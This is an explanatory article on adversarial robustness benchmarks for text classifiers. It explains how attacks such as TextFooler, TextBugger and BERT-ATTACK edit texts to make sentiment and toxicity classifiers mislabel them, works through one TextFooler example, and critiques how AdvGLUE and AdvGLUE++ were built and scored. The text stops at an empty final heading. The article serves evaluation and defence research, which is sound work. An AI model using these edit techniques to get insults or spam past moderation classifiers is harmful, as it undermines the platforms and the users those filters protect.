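# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for text classifiers: how they are built, why they saturate, and how harder ones are made

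## What is an adversarial test of a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or not toxic for a comment. Companies use classifiers to filter spam, moderate discussions and rank products by their reviews. Some people who write these texts want the classifier to err. A spammer wants the message delivered, and a user whose insult was blocked may respell it and post again. An adversarial test measures how well a classifier withstands such attempts. The tester tries to edit texts so that the classifier mislabels them while the correct label stays the same, and counts the errors. Adversarial robustness benchmarks are standard collections of these tests. Researchers use them to compare classifiers and to check defences, which are changes to a model or its training intended to make attacks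 fail.

### The classifiers

Much of the research on these tests has used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds an output layer with one unit per label and trains the model further on labelled texts (fine-tuning). The result handles only one task, so a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative cannot sort news stories by topic without a new output layer and new training data. For each text, the classifier returns a probability for every label, and most attacks use these probabilities to guide their changes to the text.

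A large language model needs no such training. The user describes the task in a prompt and the model generates an answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that more can then go wrong, because the wording of the task description and the examples in the prompt also affect the result. Generating text is also an indirect way to choose between two labels. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) note that software has to parse the answer out of the generated text, that the model's probability for that answer is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that the user pays for every generated token. Small generative models were also less accurate for a while. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), Wang and Lin left them out of a benchmark of defences because Llama3-8B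 and Phi3-3.8B did worse than BERT-style classifiers on unedited texts.

Typed decision models, which appeared in 2026, take their question and options at run time, as a prompted language model does, but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, by the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes the output as "typed probabilistic decisions". *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) explains the three question types: "Choice" picks one of several options, "Noul" (short for Bernoulli) gives the probability that a statement is true, and "Score" places the text on a scale. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), Deußer and colleagues measured 95–99% accuracy for Jev, without fine-tuning, on established tests that include two collections of film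 reviews, IMDB and SST-2. Competitors followed within weeks, including SII-Decision-27B, which performed on par with Jev across 36 datasets, as *General Decision Models* (2026) reports. Scores that close to 100% on ordinary film reviews leave little room to tell good classifiers apart, and they don't show what happens when someone deliberately edits a review.

### What makes an edit adversarial

An adversarial example is an edited text that meets two conditions: the model's answer changes, and the correct answer does not. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, put this formally, and their definition comes down to the following. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model gives to a text $x$, and $y(x)$ for the label that a careful reader would give. Starting from a text that the model gets right, the edited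 version $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad y(x') = y(x).$$

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of edited toxic comments, gives examples of edits that meet this definition and edits that do not. In one example, "Because Sword is an imbecile!" becomes "Because Sword is an knucklehead!", and a toxicity detector that flagged the original labels the edited version "benign". The edit introduced a grammatical error ("an knucklehead"), but the sentence is still an insult, so the detector is wrong. In another, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" becomes "We have capable geeks running Seattle and this state!" The detector again switches to "benign", this time correctly, because the edit turned the insult into praise. A benchmark that counted this as a failure would treat a correct answer as an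 error.

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) give a starker example. If an attacker changes "she" to "he" in a sentence and a model that identifies gender changes its output, the attack is invalid because the output should change.

One query to the model is normally enough to tell whether its answer changed. (Not quite always: Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, sent unchanged requests to Jev eight times each, and between 0% and 10% of texts drew at least one wrong answer, depending on the task.) Whether the correct label survived is a question about meaning, and attack software has no direct way to compute $y(x')$. It checks a stand-in. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require that

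$$\text{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon,$$

where Sim is the similarity of the two texts according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector of numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the attacker chooses. This is a test of resemblance, and resemblance is only loosely tied to the label. The Seattle sentence keeps seven of its nine words.

### The four parts of an attack

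An attack, in this literature, is a procedure that searches for an edit that makes a given classifier err. Researchers had published many by 2020, each with its own code, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 of them in one software library by splitting every attack into the same four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. Often any wrong label will do. For toxic comments, only "benign" counts.
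- The transformation proposes edits, for instance by swapping a word for a synonym or a letter for a look-alike.
- The constraints throw out proposals that stray too far from the original, such as those with a different part of speech or too low a similarity score.
- The search method decides which words to edit, in what order, and which proposals to keep, and it queries the classifier as it goes.

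The parts of an attack can be replaced separately. To build TaeBench, Zhu and colleagues adapted five general-purpose classifier attacks to toxicity detectors by changing only the goal function.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the idea with a five-word review, "Perfect performance by the actor". A BERT sentiment classifier labels it positive with 99% probability. The attack is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues designed, and it begins by finding the words that matter most to the classifier's output. It deletes each word $w$ in turn, queries the classifier again, and records the fall in the probability $F_Y$ of the correct label $Y$:

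$$I(w) = F_Y(x) - F_Y(x \text{ without } w).$$

(If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability.) With made-up probabilities for the intermediate steps, the ranking might look like this:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance $I(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| actor | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| performance | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| by | 0.99 | 0.00 |
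| the | 0.99 | 0.00 |

TextFooler drops "by" and "the" from the ranking, since replacing such words tends to make a sentence ungrammatical, and starts with "perfect". It looks up as many as 50 of the nearest words in a vocabulary built for finding synonyms. Suppose these include "flawless", "ideal", "spotless" and "perfection". The part-of-speech check removes "perfection", a noun. TextFooler tries the other three in the sentence one at a time, and the sentence encoder rates each version as similar enough to the original. The classifier still labels the review positive with "flawless" and "ideal", say, but it labels "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% probability, which is a real result. The attack stops after nine queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and three for the substitutes.

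If several substitutes had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one most similar to the original. If none had, it would have kept the one that lowered the probability of "positive" the most and moved on to "actor". The method is called greedy because it never undoes an earlier choice.

Jin and colleagues found that this procedure cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews averaging 20 words. It changed about one word in six and used 166 queries per review. Most of the drop came from the ranking step. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right. Removing the sentence-similarity check lowered accuracy further, from 11.5% to 6.2%. A looser constraint makes any attack look stronger, partly because it allows edits that change the meaning.

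TextFooler needs the classifier's probabilities but not its internals, so it is a black-box attack. A white-box attack can use the classifier's parameters to calculate which words matter to its prediction.

### Edits to characters, words and sentences

Later sections refer to five attacks by name, and they differ mainly in what they edit.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that mostly edits characters. It can change "foolish" to "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or the near-synonym "silly", and it picks whichever of these five edits lowers the correct label's probability most. Readers easily recognise the misspelt words, but classifiers in 2018 often looked words up in a dictionary and treated misspelt ones as unknown.

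TextFooler swaps important words for synonyms. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also swaps important words, but uses a second copy of BERT to propose replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. On IMDB reviews it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, against 13.6% for TextFooler, and used 454 queries instead of 1,134. However, a word that fits the context can still change the meaning. "Good" and "bad" fit into most of the same sentences, so for sentiment tasks the attack needs a dictionary to filter out antonyms. TextBugger's designers ran into a similar problem, because some word vectors place "better" right next to "worst".

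SememePSO, an attack by Zang and colleagues, replaces a word with another that shares its sememes (the smallest units of meaning) according to HowNet, a hand-built database. It searches for replacements using particle swarm optimization (PSO) instead of a greedy search. It keeps 60 edited versions of the text and updates them for up to 20 rounds, moving each towards its own best version so far and the best that any of them has reached.

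SCPN, a paraphrasing model from Iyyer and colleagues, rewrites a whole sentence to fit a target grammatical structure. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", it can move the clause about time to the front and produce "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief".

### Three numbers

Suppose a tester attacks a classifier on $N$ texts. The classifier gets $C$ of them right before any editing, and $R$ of them are still right under attack. The three standard measures are

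$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{R}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{C - R}{C}.$$

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly before an attack and still labels 60 of them correctly under attack, its clean accuracy is 90%, its accuracy under attack is 60%, and the attack success rate is 30/90, or 33.3%. The success rate excludes the ten texts that the classifier got wrong from the start, because the attack had no correct answer to change.

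This makes the success rate a poor summary by itself. Compare that classifier, A, with a weaker one, B:

| | Right at first | Right under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 90% | 60% | 33.3% |
| Classifier B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 40% | 33.3% |

The attack overturns a third of the correct answers in both cases, yet A gets 50% more texts right under attack. One reason Wang and Lin gave for leaving out the generative models was that a low attack success rate is misleading if the model was often wrong anyway. DecisionRobust has an example of this. Of the 30 models that Lan and colleagues tested on 141 edited texts, GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M had the lowest attack success rate, 11.4%, but it was right on only 49.6% of the originals and 46.8% of the edited versions. OpenAI Decisions was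 right on 91.4% and 77.9%, so someone choosing a classifier would prefer it, even though attacks overturned a larger share of its correct answers. Accuracy under attack, by contrast, combines resistance to edits with general competence, so a useful report also gives clean accuracy.

Success rates from different papers are often not comparable, even when they have the same name, because papers count attempts and successes differently. Zhu and colleagues count successes over all attacked texts, including those the model might have got wrong without any edit. If classifier A's ten initial errors remain errors, its success rate by this definition is 40% instead of 33.3%, and B's is 60%. Rates can also differ when each text has several edited versions. Lan and colleagues report one rate that counts a text as broken if any version succeeds, and another that counts every version separately. If one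 of five versions works, the text counts as one success in one attempt for the first rate and one success in five attempts for the second.

Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on the attack. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on one small sentiment classifier with 77.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% under HotFlip, which swaps words using the model's gradients, and to 2.2% under TextFooler.

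### Fixed test sets and live attacks

A tester can turn attacks into a benchmark in two ways. One is to build a fixed test set by generating adversarial examples once, against one or more surrogate models, and then giving the same texts to every model. The other is to use a live attack, which the tester runs afresh against each model.

Live attacks need far more computation per model than a fixed set of examples. On Jev, Lan and colleagues counted an average of 329 queries per text for TextFooler, 2,027 for SememePSO and 5,756 for Charmer, a character-level attack, though only 11 for SCPN. Zhu and colleagues report that running their attacks from 185,000 starting texts against a single toxicity detector took about 29.9 hours, and a live benchmark has to repeat a run like this for each new model. With a fixed set, the maker runs the attacks once, and every later model needs one query per example.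 The maker can also have people check the labels before anyone uses the set, which can't be done in advance for a live attack because it produces new texts on every run.

A fixed set gives all models the same texts, and it works even for models that return only a label, without probabilities. But it relies on transfer, the success of an example against a model it was not made for, and transfer is often weak. Jin and colleagues collected the edited IMDB reviews that a small convolutional network had misclassified and gave them to BERT, which classified 90.2% of them correctly. When they attacked BERT directly, its accuracy on the same dataset was 13.6%. A good score on examples made for another model is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform under the strongest attack.

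The surrogate itself looks less robust than it would in an even comparison, because the attack searches for edits that break it. Among label-checked edits that Charmer found by querying Jev, 93.1% of texts broke Jev, 28.2% broke the decision model KEV and 12.9% broke another, AutoTrust. These figures don't show that AutoTrust is seven times as robust as Jev, because nobody ran the search against AutoTrust. It is fairer to compare held-out models, which played no part in generating or selecting the examples.

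A live attack treats models more evenly in this respect because it searches for each model's own weaknesses, which makes it the natural choice for testing a defence. But the models are then tested on different texts, some of which may no longer fit their original label, and the results depend on how many queries the tester allows.

Both kinds of test become less useful over time. The texts in a fixed set are public, and Zhang and colleagues warn that language models train on so much data that it can include test examples. A model may then do well because it has seen the answers. A live attack writes new texts each time, so memorising old ones helps little, but its method becomes dated. Wang and Lin noted in 2025 that TextAttack offered only attacks developed before 2021, and that OpenAttack, the other widely used library, stopped at 2020. Wang and Lin tested their defences with TextFooler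 and TextBugger, which anyone designing a defence in 2024 had been able to study for about five years.

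## How is a fixed test set made from automatic attacks?

Around 2020, researchers who proposed a defence also chose the attacks to test it against. Some used adversarial texts that people had written and others ran an automatic attack, so their results were hard to compare. In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), Wang, Xu and colleagues built a common test set called AdvGLUE. They ran published attacks against three surrogate models, put the output through two automatic filters, and paid people to check most of what was left.

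Later makers of fixed sets have kept this order. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which deals with Tibetan script, cites the experience with AdvGLUE and sets out the same steps. The maker generates examples, filters them by adjustable conditions, and then asks annotators to rate from 1 to 5 how closely each remaining example looks and reads like its original. Only examples that every annotator rates 4 or 5 go into the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also filtered the output of their attacks on toxicity detectors.

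### Source texts and surrogates

AdvGLUE starts from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks with public training data. Wang and colleagues used five of them:

| Task | What the classifier decides | AdvGLUE test examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 422 |
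| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | 1,864 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |
| RTE | whether one text entails another | 304 |

Wang and colleagues took the texts to attack from GLUE's development sets, the labelled examples that developers hold back from training to check their models. They used every text for SST-2 (872) and RTE (277) and sampled 1,000 for each of the larger tasks. They left out CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, because it had no well-defined automatic attack. Developers train on the ordinary GLUE training data, so they can train a model once and compare its GLUE and AdvGLUE scores.

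Only SST-2 involves classifying a single text. In the other four tasks, the label depends on how two texts relate, so the label is easier to change by accident. For example, replacing "film" with "documentary" rarely changes whether a review is positive, but it can easily change whether two questions mean the same thing.

The three surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT with the same basic design but more training) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all fine-tuned on GLUE.

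### Fourteen sources of examples

Wang and colleagues count 14 attacks, though several of these are not attacks in the sense of a search against a classifier.

Five of them edit words. Four are TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and SememePSO, with small changes of settings. TextBugger, for example, only makes typos here and does not use synonyms. The fifth, CompAttack, is a white-box attack of the team's own that combines typos with word substitutions. It looks for a change $e^*$ to the word vectors that minimises

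$$\|e^*\|_p + c \cdot g(x'),$$

where the first term measures the size of the change, $g$ is the attack's objective, and $c$ sets the balance between them. It therefore tends to alter few words.

Three more attacks rewrite the sentence. SCPN paraphrases it to fit each of ten common grammatical templates. T3, another white-box attack, adjusts the vector that represents the root of the sentence's syntax tree and turns the result back into text. AdvFever applies 23 hand-written rules that are supposed to preserve its meaning.

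Two sources add a distraction without changing the original words. One, from a collection called StressTest, appends phrases such as "and true is true". The other, from the testing method CheckList, inserts a random web address or user name. Wang and colleagues did not use distractions on QQP because an extra phrase might make the two questions in a pair differ in meaning.

People wrote the examples in the last four sources, or the templates used to generate them. CheckList supplies sentences about time and negation, such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying". StressTest supplies numerical reasoning problems. ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool a model, and AdvSQuAD pairs questions with sentences that only look like answers. For example, a classifier has to label a sentence about the "Champ Bowl" as not answering a question about what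 day the Super Bowl took place. None of these four sources edits GLUE texts, so their examples have no original versions to compare with.

### The transfer filter

The first automatic filter removes edits that fool only some of the surrogates. Suppose an attack on BERT has produced an edited text $x'$ from an original with label $y$. The filter runs $x'$ through RoBERTa and the RoBERTa ensemble as well and keeps it only if all three are now wrong:

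$$f_1(x') \neq y, \quad f_2(x') \neq y, \quad f_3(x') \neq y.$$

This requirement addresses weak transfer by discarding examples that exploit a quirk of one surrogate. But two of the three surrogates are built from RoBERTa and probably share many of its errors, so the requirement is less strict than it seems.

The filter also compares the models' new answer with the label of the original text, even when the edit has made that label wrong. For example, the edit that turned Seattle's "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks" would transfer perfectly, since any competent toxicity detector would switch to "benign". A filter that selects for transfer can therefore raise the share of mislabelled examples in a set, and the maker needs another check to remove them.

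### Counting changed words

Wang and colleagues call their second automatic filter "fidelity", and it is meant to keep edits close to the original meaning. It works differently for the two kinds of edit. For word-level attacks it computes the word modification rate,

$$\frac{\text{number of words changed}}{\text{number of words in the text}},$$

and drops the example if the rate is above 15%. In a 20-word review an attack may change three words but not four. "Spotless performance by the actor", TextFooler's successful edit from the previous section, changes one word in five, so AdvGLUE would have rejected it. In fact no text of six words or fewer can pass, because even one changed word is at least 16.7% of it.

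The limit removes texts that an attack rewrote heavily, which are often garbled. But it counts a typo, a synonym and an opposite as one changed word each. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an Arabic book review called a novel great, but a translation tool rendered it as "The novel is terrible, its only flaw is the last part". An attack that replaced "great" with "terrible" in the English sentence would have changed one word in 11, or 9%, well within the limit. Competent sentiment classifiers would all have switched to "negative", so the edited text would also have passed the transfer filter.

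### BERTScore

A paraphrase can change most of the words and keep the meaning, so counting changed words doesn't work for sentence-level attacks. AdvGLUE instead uses BERTScore, a similarity measure that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed for grading machine translations against human ones.

BERT, or a similar model, splits both texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. BERTScore then compares every token of one text with every token of the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. Each token keeps only its best match. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the score of an edited text $x'$ against its original $x$ is

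$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}'_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}'_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, $R$, falls if the edit loses something from the original, and precision, $P$, falls if the edit adds something. $F$ combines the two. Zhang and colleagues tested the measure on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, and it agreed with human judges better than earlier measures did.

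It is still an average over tokens, so one word has little influence on it. For example, an edit might replace one word in a nine-word sentence. With made-up similarities of 0.95 for each of the eight unchanged words (their vectors shift slightly because a neighbour changed) and 0.50 for the new word, recall is $(8 \times 0.95 + 0.50)/9 = 0.90$. A new word with that similarity could be a loose synonym or an antonym of the original.

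Words with opposite meanings often get high BERTScores because they appear in the same contexts, and BERT learns its vectors from contexts. Saadany and colleagues found a tweet whose author marvelled at an amount of "happiness", which Twitter's translation tool rendered as "anger". The BERTScore between the wrong translation and the right one was 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, and Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them against the average for random sentence pairs. Saadany and colleagues got stronger evidence from a larger test, in which people rated how well 400 translated tweets, 300 of which got the sentiment wrong, conveyed the original feeling. Neither BERTScore nor two older measures had a correlation above 0.39 with these ratings.

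BERTScore and related measures have similar trouble with negation. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review several studies in which these measures rated a sentence and its negation as highly similar. After they trained a sentence encoder on pairs of negated and paraphrased sentences, its penalty for a negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 on a set of deliberately damaged translations. The training barely changed its penalty for an altered number, which went from 0.01 to 0.02.

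BERTScore also handles numbers poorly. *FinNuE* (2025) examines financial sentences and finds that the score stays high when a revenue increase is changed from 4% to 40%. BERTScore matches the two numbers as strings of symbols that share a digit and doesn't account for their size.

For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues kept the examples from each sentence-level attack that scored as most similar, but they state no minimum score. If an attack produces mostly bad paraphrases, the least bad ones are still kept. The ranking can also favour an edit that changes the meaning over one that preserves it, because inserting "not" lowers very few terms of the average, whereas a thorough paraphrase lowers many.

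One of the examples that Wang and colleagues print from the finished benchmark has the wrong label. GLUE has a pair of questions about mixed martial arts, "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", labeled "not equivalent" because the ages differ. A sentence-level attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?", so both questions now ask about the same age. All three surrogates correctly answered "equivalent", but AdvGLUE counts that answer as an error. The example passed the transfer filter, the BERTScore ranking and the human annotators' review.

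### Merging and hiding the test set

The filters and the annotators together removed about nine in ten of the raw examples. To keep an example, annotators had to agree on its original label by at least four votes to one. Distractions and human-written examples skipped these checks because Wang and colleagues considered them valid, either by construction or because people had already checked them for an earlier dataset. To keep any one attack from dominating, the researchers took the average number of examples left per filtered attack and drew about that many from each unfiltered source, with the same mix of labels.

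The resulting 4,978 test examples are less even than this suggests:

| Source | Examples | Share | Filtered and checked for AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 933 | 18.7% | yes |
| SememePSO | 496 | 10.0% | yes |
| TextFooler | 431 | 8.7% | yes |
| CompAttack | 362 | 7.3% | yes |
| BERT-ATTACK | 324 | 6.5% | yes |
| SCPN, T3 and AdvFever | 672 | 13.5% | yes |
| Distractions | 1,013 | 20.3% | no |
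| CheckList templates | 303 | 6.1% | no |
| StressTest (numbers) | 194 | 3.9% | no |
| ANLI | 193 | 3.9% | no |
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 1.1% | no |

AdvGLUE contains nearly three times as many typos as BERT-ATTACK substitutions. More than a third of its examples (1,760) never went through the transfer filter, so they weren't selected for fooling the surrogates. Skipping the label check seems harmless when the attack adds a web address to the end of a question, but it means that only about 65% of AdvGLUE fits its description as a filtered, human-checked set.

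Wang and colleagues divided the GLUE source texts 9 to 1. Edits of the larger part became the hidden test set. Edits of the smaller part, along with a tenth of the human-written material, became a public development set of 738 examples. Splitting by source text prevents edits of the same sentence from appearing in both sets. Developers could not download the test set, so they uploaded their model to a server, which ran it and returned the scores. This protected the test examples from ending up in training data until January 2024, when the team published the test set with full annotations, according to AdvGLUE's website. A model trained since then may have been trained on it.

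### The scores in 2021

The headline score is an average over the five tasks, each with equal weight. One RTE example therefore counts nearly five times as much as one SST-2 example. For QQP the score is itself the average of accuracy and F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, so the total is close to accuracy under attack but not identical to it. At release the scores were:

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
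|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |

Every model lost more than 30 points. ELECTRA had the best GLUE score of the ten and came eighth on AdvGLUE. BERT did worse than random guessing on all five tasks, which is less surprising than it sounds, since most of the examples are in the set because BERT and RoBERTa models got them wrong. (The BERT and RoBERTa in the table are not the surrogates themselves. Wang and colleagues trained them separately, with different random seeds.)

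The defences SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT did little to raise scores. SMART and FreeLB train a model to give stable answers when its word vectors shift slightly. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points and FreeLB raised it by 0.3, while InfoBERT, which draws on information theory, lowered it by 4.2. On BERT, SMART lowered the score by 3.4 points. Without any defence, DeBERTa scored 10.7 points more than RoBERTa, so in 2021 a developer could gain more by switching to a better model than by defending an old one.

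Scores differ widely between tasks, so the model with the highest average isn't necessarily the best sentiment classifier. DeBERTa led overall but came sixth on SST-2, the one task that resembles review or comment filtering. It scored 57.9, behind ALBERT (66.8), RoBERTa with FreeLB (61.7), T5 (60.6), ELECTRA (58.6) and plain RoBERTa (58.5). Its overall lead came largely from RTE, where it scored 78.9 and ELECTRA scored 23.0.

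Accuracy depended on the type of example as much as on the task. DeBERTa correctly classified 74.9% of the examples with typos but only 22.8% of the ANLI pairs. The models generally did worst on human-written examples, which have no unedited counterpart in GLUE. A low score on them may reflect difficult reasoning as much as a lack of robustness, and AdvGLUE's average does not separate the two.

### AdvGLUE++

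By 2023 GPT-4 scored 78% on AdvGLUE from a prompt alone. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, extended the benchmark as AdvGLUE++ because examples made against BERT-like models might understate the weaknesses of newer ones. Its surrogates were Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, three open chat models descended from Meta's LLaMA. These models answer in text, so *DecodingTrust* adapted the attacks to use the probability that the model assigns to each candidate answer, such as "positive" or "negative", given the prompt.

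*DecodingTrust* kept AdvGLUE's tasks and source texts but used only word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack, a white-box method that uses gradients to pick replacement words. The resulting test set has about 42,000 examples, more than eight times as many as AdvGLUE's. It could be this large partly because its construction was simpler. *DecodingTrust* describes no transfer filter, no limit on changed words and no human check of the labels.

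AdvGLUE++ did prove harder. GPT-4 averaged 55.6% on the examples made against Alpaca, 59.0% on those made against Vicuna and 63.3% on those made against StableVicuna. But some individual scores are suspiciously low. On the Alpaca examples for QQP, GPT-4 scored 23.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.6%, when random guessing would give about 50%. On AdvGLUE's QQP examples, they had scored 92.2% and 82.0%. Either the edits transferred extraordinarily well, or many of them changed whether the two questions mean the same, in which case the models were marked wrong for correct answers. Changing one word is often enough to make two questions differ in meaning. Without human labels for the edited pairs, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

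*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) still uses AdvGLUE++, taking adversarial examples for SST-2, QQP and MNLI from it to study language models compressed by low-rank factorization, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. The paper describes the attacks as largely preserving meaning and finds that compression generally makes models more robust, as measured by the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++. That finding depends on whether the labels are still correct after the edits. Where an edit changed the correct answer but not the label, a model that does not respond to the edit keeps its old answer and is marked correct, so compression could appear to improve robustness simply by making a model less sensitive to wording.

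## How often does an adversarial edit change the correct label?

If attacks often change the correct answer, low scores on AdvGLUE++ may reflect wrong labels rather than weak models. Several teams have asked people to judge how often this happens, with very different results. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found that people gave 85.9% of the texts edited by TextFooler their original label. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful edits are valid. Much of the gap arises because the first study asked whether a text was positive or negative, while the second asked whether each replaced word preserved the meaning.

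### Label, meaning, grammar and naturalness

An edited text can keep the original's label, keep its meaning, be grammatical, and be natural enough that a reader would not suspect a computer of altering it. Papers on attacks often conflate these four properties, but an edit can have some of them without the others.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, shows several edits of one negative film review. In the original, the film "winds up accomplishing neither in full" and leaves the reviewer "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". TextFooler changed "winds up" to "gusty up" and "dissatisfied" to "incensed". The result is ungrammatical and exaggerates the reviewer's annoyance, but it is still a negative review. BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, changed only "dissatisfied" to "satisfied".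 That version reads well, but its verdict is now positive. The classifier switched to "positive" for both edits, which was wrong for TextFooler's version and right for BAE's.

An edit can also change the correct label without changing the meaning, though this is rare. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that separates modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but can change the correct label.

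For a benchmark's answer key, it matters only whether an edit changes the correct label, but other properties can matter to an attacker, depending on the goal. Morris and colleagues note that someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar, whereas people who download an illegally shared document may know that someone altered it and not care. Similarly, an insult is still insulting when it is misspelt.

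### What people say when asked for the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers for film reviews and Yelp reviews, and recruited 378 participants. Each participant read five edited and five unedited texts of at most 50 words, in random order, and labelled each one positive or negative. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 71.86% of the edited texts and 88.78% of the unedited ones.

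It would be wrong to conclude that the edits changed the label of the other 28%, because participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of texts that nobody had edited. Suppose that people make mistakes at that rate throughout, and that an edit either leaves the label alone or reverses it. The share of reversed labels, $q$, then satisfies

$$0.8878\,(1-q) + 0.1122\,q = 0.7186,$$

which gives $q \approx 22\%$. If the bad edits instead make a text so unclear that people guess, the share of bad edits comes out at about 44%. The truth is probably a mixture of the two.

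The averages hide large differences between attacks. The participants also rated the other three properties, partly on other texts:

| Attack | Original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Grammar errors added | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 29.0% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 16.4% | 55.9% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% | 68.5% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% | 63.9% |
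| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 43.9% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 47.0% | 59.1% |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | – | – | 21.4% |

BAE and CLARE added the fewest grammar errors, but people labelled their edits least accurately, barely better than chance. Both use a language model to suggest replacements, as BERT-ATTACK does, so they share its problem with antonyms. TextFooler and IGA instead choose words with similar vectors. About half of their edits added a grammar error, yet people labelled them nearly as accurately as the originals. Keeping only the most fluent edits could therefore leave a benchmark with more wrong labels.

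Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words an attack changed and whether people still gave the original label, although people found more heavily edited texts more suspicious and less clear. This suggests that AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words does little to protect sentiment labels.

Searching for a successful attack may favour texts whose correct label is easily changed. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a test with 100 successful attacks in which annotators judged sentiment before and after a synonym swap. They found that the swap preserved the sentiment of 85% of the original texts, but only 71% of the similar texts that a search had constructed so that the swap would fool a classifier.

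### Sentiment, toxicity and inference

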